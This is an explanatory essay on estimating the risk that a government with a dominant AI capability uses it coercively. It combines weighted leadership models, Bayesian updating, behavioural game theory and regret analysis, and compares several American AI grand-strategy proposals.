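Here the analyst weights each model by the probability that it describes the government in office, and estimates the chance of coercive use during one leader's term. All the numbers are invented.

| Decision model | Weight | Chance of coercive use | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating leader | 60% | 5% | 3 points |
| Reckless leader | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
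| Divided government | 20% | 15% | 3 points |
| All three | 100% | | 14% |

More than half of the total comes from the case of a reckless leader, although the analyst gives that case only a one-in-five chance. An analyst who used only the most likely model would have reported 5 per cent.

The table also suggests that studying how often reckless people reach high office, and what restrains them once they are in office, would be more useful than refining the model of a calculating leader who is already fairly safe. If a better rational-actor model halved the calculating leader's figure, the total would fall by only 1.5 points. Moving ten points of weight from the calculating leader to the reckless one would raise the total by 3.5 points.

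A dominant capability could last longer than the leader who first had it. If each of three terms brings a new government with the same odds of being calculating, reckless or divided, the chance of at least one coercive use is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36 per cent. If the same kind of government stayed in power throughout, the chance would be about 32 per cent. Leaders' beliefs could also change. If a shrinking lead doubled the chance of coercive use for all three kinds of government in the last term, the 36 per cent would rise to about 47 per cent.

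The weights should change with the evidence. After each term, the analyst multiplies each model's weight by the probability of what happened under that model, then rescales the weights to add up to 100 per cent. The reckless leader's weight starts at 20 per cent, and it falls to 14 per cent after a term without coercion or rises to 57 per cent after a term with it. A term without coercion is weak evidence that a leader is careful, because even the reckless leader in this example uses coercion less than half the time. After a change of leadership, the analyst should move the weights part of the way back to their starting values.

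Analysts should write down in advance which events would change the weights, and by how much, so that it is harder to excuse a favoured government later. For example, they might decide that a reckless leader is three times as likely as either of the other governments to dismiss officials who question a plan. Such a dismissal would raise the reckless leader's weight to 43 per cent, and the chance of coercive use in one term from 14 to 21 per cent. Secretly giving commanders authority to attack would also count against a leader, while allowing independent tests of the AI would count in the leader's favour.

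### Where the numbers could come from

No single method can supply these numbers, because the cases that most resemble AI dominance are few and most of the evidence comes from less similar situations.

Structured case comparison, a method the political scientist Alexander George developed in the 1970s, means asking the same questions of every case. For each holder, the analyst would ask what it could do, what its leaders thought it could do, how the target could hit back, who proposed force and who could stop it. The cases might be the American atomic monopoly, Johnson's decision on China in 1964, the Soviet hints of an attack in 1969 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In three of them the target had no nuclear weapons, but the stronger state attacked only Iraq, so the lack of a nuclear deterrent isn't enough to explain the attack. Four cases are enough to rule out a simple explanation like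 this one, but too few to show whether a reckless leader's chance of using coercion is 40 per cent or 20.

Experts can supply percentages, but their forecasts are often poor. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades and reported in 2005 that the average expert did little better than very simple rules. In later tournaments, he and his colleagues found that selected, trained forecasters working in teams did much better, mostly on questions that would be settled within about a year. Such forecasters could usefully estimate whether a president will dismiss a particular official by next June, but their estimate of what that president would do with a decisive AI deserves much less trust, because nobody has ever been able to score a forecast of that kind.

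An agent-based simulation models many states or officials that follow simple rules and respond to one another. It can show what happens when leaders change, a lead shrinks and rivals copy the holder, all at the same time. *Fortune Favours the Bold* used this method to find that overconfidence could benefit a state. A simulation helps analysts discover which assumptions matter, but running it many times provides no evidence that real leaders follow its rules. Analysts should vary the payoffs as well as the rules, because adding risks that accumulate to Root's model changes the outcome from mutual sabotage to possible cooperation.

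Behavioural game theory replaces perfect reasoners with players who reason as people do in experiments. One version, called level-*k*, starts with a level-0 player who chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. Most people in experiments seem to think only one or two steps ahead.

This can change whether governments race or hold back. In the coordination game that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built at RAND, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from acceleration is 30 and the other numbers stay as they were in the earlier example. But a level-1 government expects its rival to hold back only half the time, so holding back is worth 35 on average (the mean of 60 and 10) and accelerating is worth 40 (the mean of 50 and 30). The level-1 government therefore accelerates, and so does a level-2 government and every level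 above it.

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same two stable outcomes but different payoffs. In it, a level-1 government expects 5 from holding back and 1.5 from racing, so it holds back, as do governments at every higher level. We therefore can't predict that governments will reach mutual restraint just from knowing that it is stable. The experiments behind level-*k* mostly involve students playing for small sums without talking to each other. Governments can negotiate, which should make coordination easier, although they can also lie.

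### Choosing a strategy without trusting the weights

A government may have to choose a strategy before anyone can justify how much weight to give each model of state decisions. *Robust decision-making*, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, is designed for this. Analysts test a proposed strategy against a wide range of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, and revise it so that it fails less often or less badly. They look for a strategy that does tolerably under every plausible model, even if another would do better under the model they think most likely. Water agencies have used the method to plan for an uncertain climate.

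One way to compare strategies is by *regret*, which is the difference between a strategy's loss and the smallest loss that any available strategy would have had in the same conditions. Suppose a government can race for a dominant AI or agree to mutual restraint, but doesn't know whether its own future leaders will be careful or reckless. These losses are also invented:

| | Loss under careful leaders | Loss under reckless leaders | Largest regret |
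|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Restraint | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If the leaders turn out to be careful, a government loses 2 more by choosing restraint than by racing. If they turn out to be reckless, it loses 5 more by racing. A government that wants to minimise its largest regret therefore chooses restraint.

Now suppose that restraint would let a rival win, raising the loss from restraint under careful leaders to 7. The largest regret from restraint becomes 6, so the government should race. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, supports a loss this high by arguing that authoritarian states could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. If a rival's victory also raised the loss from restraint under reckless leaders, racing would look better still. The choice in this example changes when the loss from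 restraint under careful leaders passes 6, so much of the debate over racing is about whether restraint would let a rival win.

The regret rule does not use probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts them. But if the government had good reason to think the chance of reckless leaders was only 20 per cent, the average loss in the original table would be 2.8 for racing and 3.4 for restraint. Racing has the lower average unless the chance of reckless leaders is above about 29 per cent. A government that chooses restraint at 20 per cent accepts a higher average loss to protect itself in case its estimate is wrong.

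The rule also has a stranger fault: adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Imagine a crash programme that gains 3 under careful leaders and loses 20 under reckless ones. Its largest regret is 15, so the government rejects it. But because the programme would have gained 3 under careful leaders, restraint's largest regret rises to 6 while racing's stays at 5, and the government switches from restraint to racing. Analysts should check whether their recommendation stays the same when they add or remove options like this.

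Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that catastrophic and irreversible risks should first limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should favour their own citizens only within that limit. Leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone, whatever their nationality. If a loss above 8 counts as catastrophic, this rule excludes racing in both versions of the example, even when restraint means a loss of 7. The rule is harder to apply if every option carries some risk of catastrophe, as supporters of racing would say it does.

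A new option may give the best result. Suppose the government could keep developing AI while spending heavily on protection against accidents, attacks and misuse, and that its loss would be 2 under careful leaders and 6 under reckless ones. This option's largest regret would be only 1 in both versions of the example. These numbers are invented, and a real strategy with such low regret is hard to find. Several recent American proposals are attempts to find one.

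### What four American strategies ask of leaders

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires the least of leaders in a crisis. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about their paper, they compare the path to AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where much of the aim is to survive. They think governments have limited influence over how fast the technology advances and can't see far ahead. They therefore argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

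The idea comes from nuclear history. In the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would disarm it. By the late 1960s both had forces that could survive one, so leaders had more time to decide, and a mistake or misunderstanding was less likely to be fatal. Frelinger writes that "time is an asset". This is a sensible way to plan for leaders who may be frightened or wrong, but it helps less against a leader who wants to attack. In the two-period example, a holder is more likely to attack when it would lose less in a war, and protecting its industry and cities reduces those losses. The nuclear balance became calmer because both sides could retaliate, so protecting only the holder might have the opposite effect.

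Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, deals with this partly through promises to the rival. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. It would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, improve its intelligence on foreign AI, and make its infrastructure and society more resilient. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part, and includes in it the ability to retaliate after an AI-enabled attack.

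Mazarr offers this as an alternative to MAIM, the sabotage regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM gets the nuclear comparison backwards, because it bases stability on a readiness to strike first, while the Cold War balance depended on neither side being able to do so successfully.

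Mazarr's own plan depends heavily on what leaders perceive. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and thinks leaders will see this clearly enough to be less tempted to use force. If so, even a fairly impulsive government would have no single moment when an attack looked decisive. But he accepts that leaders who expected a sudden change might act dangerously even if they were wrong. Supporters of MAIM can also object that a promise not to sabotage would remove the main threat against a rival that did make a sudden bid for dominance. The promise is also vulnerable to a type shift, so the plan is safest where it relies on resilience.

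Getting such promises would take considerable work. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) points to the November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. RAND regards this as a modest foundation and says further progress will need deliberate diplomacy. Under a divided-government model, progress would also need an official or agency with enough influence to keep the work going when other disputes distracted leaders.

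In CSIS's case for restraint, the word instead refers to a school of American grand strategy that favours fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure. They say a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security. They would invest in data, computing and energy, and use fewer punitive trade measures, partly because the United States depends on other countries for materials and equipment. China, for example, controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply.

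This strategy would be hard for leaders to follow, because they would have to accept several centres of AI power and ignore a rival's gains that did not threaten the country. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that the Trump administration's overseas raids and threats to take territory don't fit their advice. They also expect technology companies to push the strategy towards their own interests, and say that grand strategy "has often been an illusion". Anyone who thinks AI could cancel nuclear deterrence will reject their starting point. Another weakness is their hope that drones and software will replace many soldiers. That would save money, but it would also make it easier for a reckless president to start a war, because fewer American families would have someone at risk.

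RAND's Freedom of Action strategy comes closest to robust decision-making. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (RAND, 2026) argues that every simple strategy depends on unsettled assumptions, and that committing to one strategy too early or too late closes off the others. Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025) compared six such strategies and looked for "no-regret" steps worth taking in any case.

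*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises RAND's seven strategies for advanced AI. Three involve living with it. The United States could dominate its development and suppress others, build it jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare through voluntary commitments, testing and incident reports. Three involve preventing or surviving it: a verified global moratorium, an American halt backed by threats to destroy foreign programmes, and, if everything else fails, hardened settlements where some people could survive. The seventh is to accelerate development and trust markets to produce safety.

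Which of these is best depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether states can cooperate on restraint, whether a decisive advantage is possible, and whether anyone can suppress an AI programme. Until those are clearer, RAND would invest in safety research, ways of verifying agreements, better security agencies, and emergency plans. An earlier RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), illustrates the danger of concentrating on one problem. A crash programme to build AGI might preserve the American lead but provoke China to race. A moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let another country get ahead.

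The five uncertainties do not include whether American leaders will choose well. This is a serious gap because the strategy preserves options for whoever is in office later, including dominance and the destruction of foreign programmes. Although more options help a careful leader, a reckless one may use the worst of them. If future leaders may not be careful, the government should decide now which options to make harder to use, for example by requiring several people to approve an attack. It should keep open those that would do little harm under a reckless leader, such as verification tools and emergency plans.

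Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead emphasises that preserving options is very expensive. He thinks current American policy mostly accelerates AI development, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes. A divided government may also struggle to fund measures whose benefits depend on a future that many officials don't expect.

The most direct opponents of waiting think the lead will soon disappear. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that AI discoveries will spread quickly to rivals, and that Washington must build a lasting advantage before they do. It calls for a "conversion machine", meaning the institutional capacity to turn breakthroughs into security capabilities before rivals can. This capacity would suit a calculating government that used it mainly for defence, but under the reckless model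 it would leave less time for anyone to object.

Resilience is the part of these proposals that depends least on which model of leadership is right. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) recommends making it the central goal of policy because experts disagree so much about where AI is going. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience is useful if things go well and may decide whether a country survives if they go badly. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) adds that a society can't build the institutions it needs to live with AI unless competition between states stays reasonably stable. Hospitals that can work without a network and power stations that can recover from a cyberattack are good investments under all three decision models, and they hardly threaten anyone. Protecting data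 centres and command systems is also useful, but a rival may see it as preparation for war.

### Whether such a model could ever be wrong

A fair objection to a mixture of models is that it can explain any outcome. The analyst can attribute restraint to a calculating leader, an attack to a reckless one, and confused action to a divided government. Allison's critics made much the same complaint about his third model. A rational-actor model with one stated set of aims can at least be contradicted by what a government does.

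Analysts should expose the mixture to that risk too, by publishing its rules, weights and predictions before the event and then scoring the predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose coercive use occurs in one of ten four-year terms. The scores for a forecast of 14 per cent every term would total 0.916, while those for the calculating leader's 5 per cent would total 0.925, so the two would differ only slightly after 40 years.

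Analysts can't wait forty years, so they need to predict smaller decisions that happen more often. For example, a Defense Department committee must report on advanced AI by 31 January 2027. If leaders consider AGI urgent and the government acts as one, the report should arrive on time and budgets should soon follow its advice. If routines drive decisions, the report is more likely to be late and to recommend that each agency continue what it already does. One report would prove very little, but fifty such predictions over two years could show which model deserves more weight.

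Analysts can also test the rules on past cases that they didn't use to write them. For example, they could base the rules on decisions made before 1991 and use them to predict later ones, consulting only documents that existed before each decision. It is hard to do this fairly for a case like the Iraq war, because analysts already know how it turned out. Choosing less famous crises would help, as would having one person prepare the documents and another make the prediction without knowing which country is involved.

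The tests should cover what officials said and did as well as whether the government attacked, because these details can separate models that predict the same outcome. A calculating government and a divided one might both have held back in 1950, but only the divided model would lead us to expect a navy secretary to call publicly for war while the president's staff rejected it.

If the model of a calculating leader predicts new cases as well alone as the mixture does, analysts should drop the other models, because the simpler account is better. The mixture also fails this test if it predicts better only after analysts have adjusted its weights to fit those cases.
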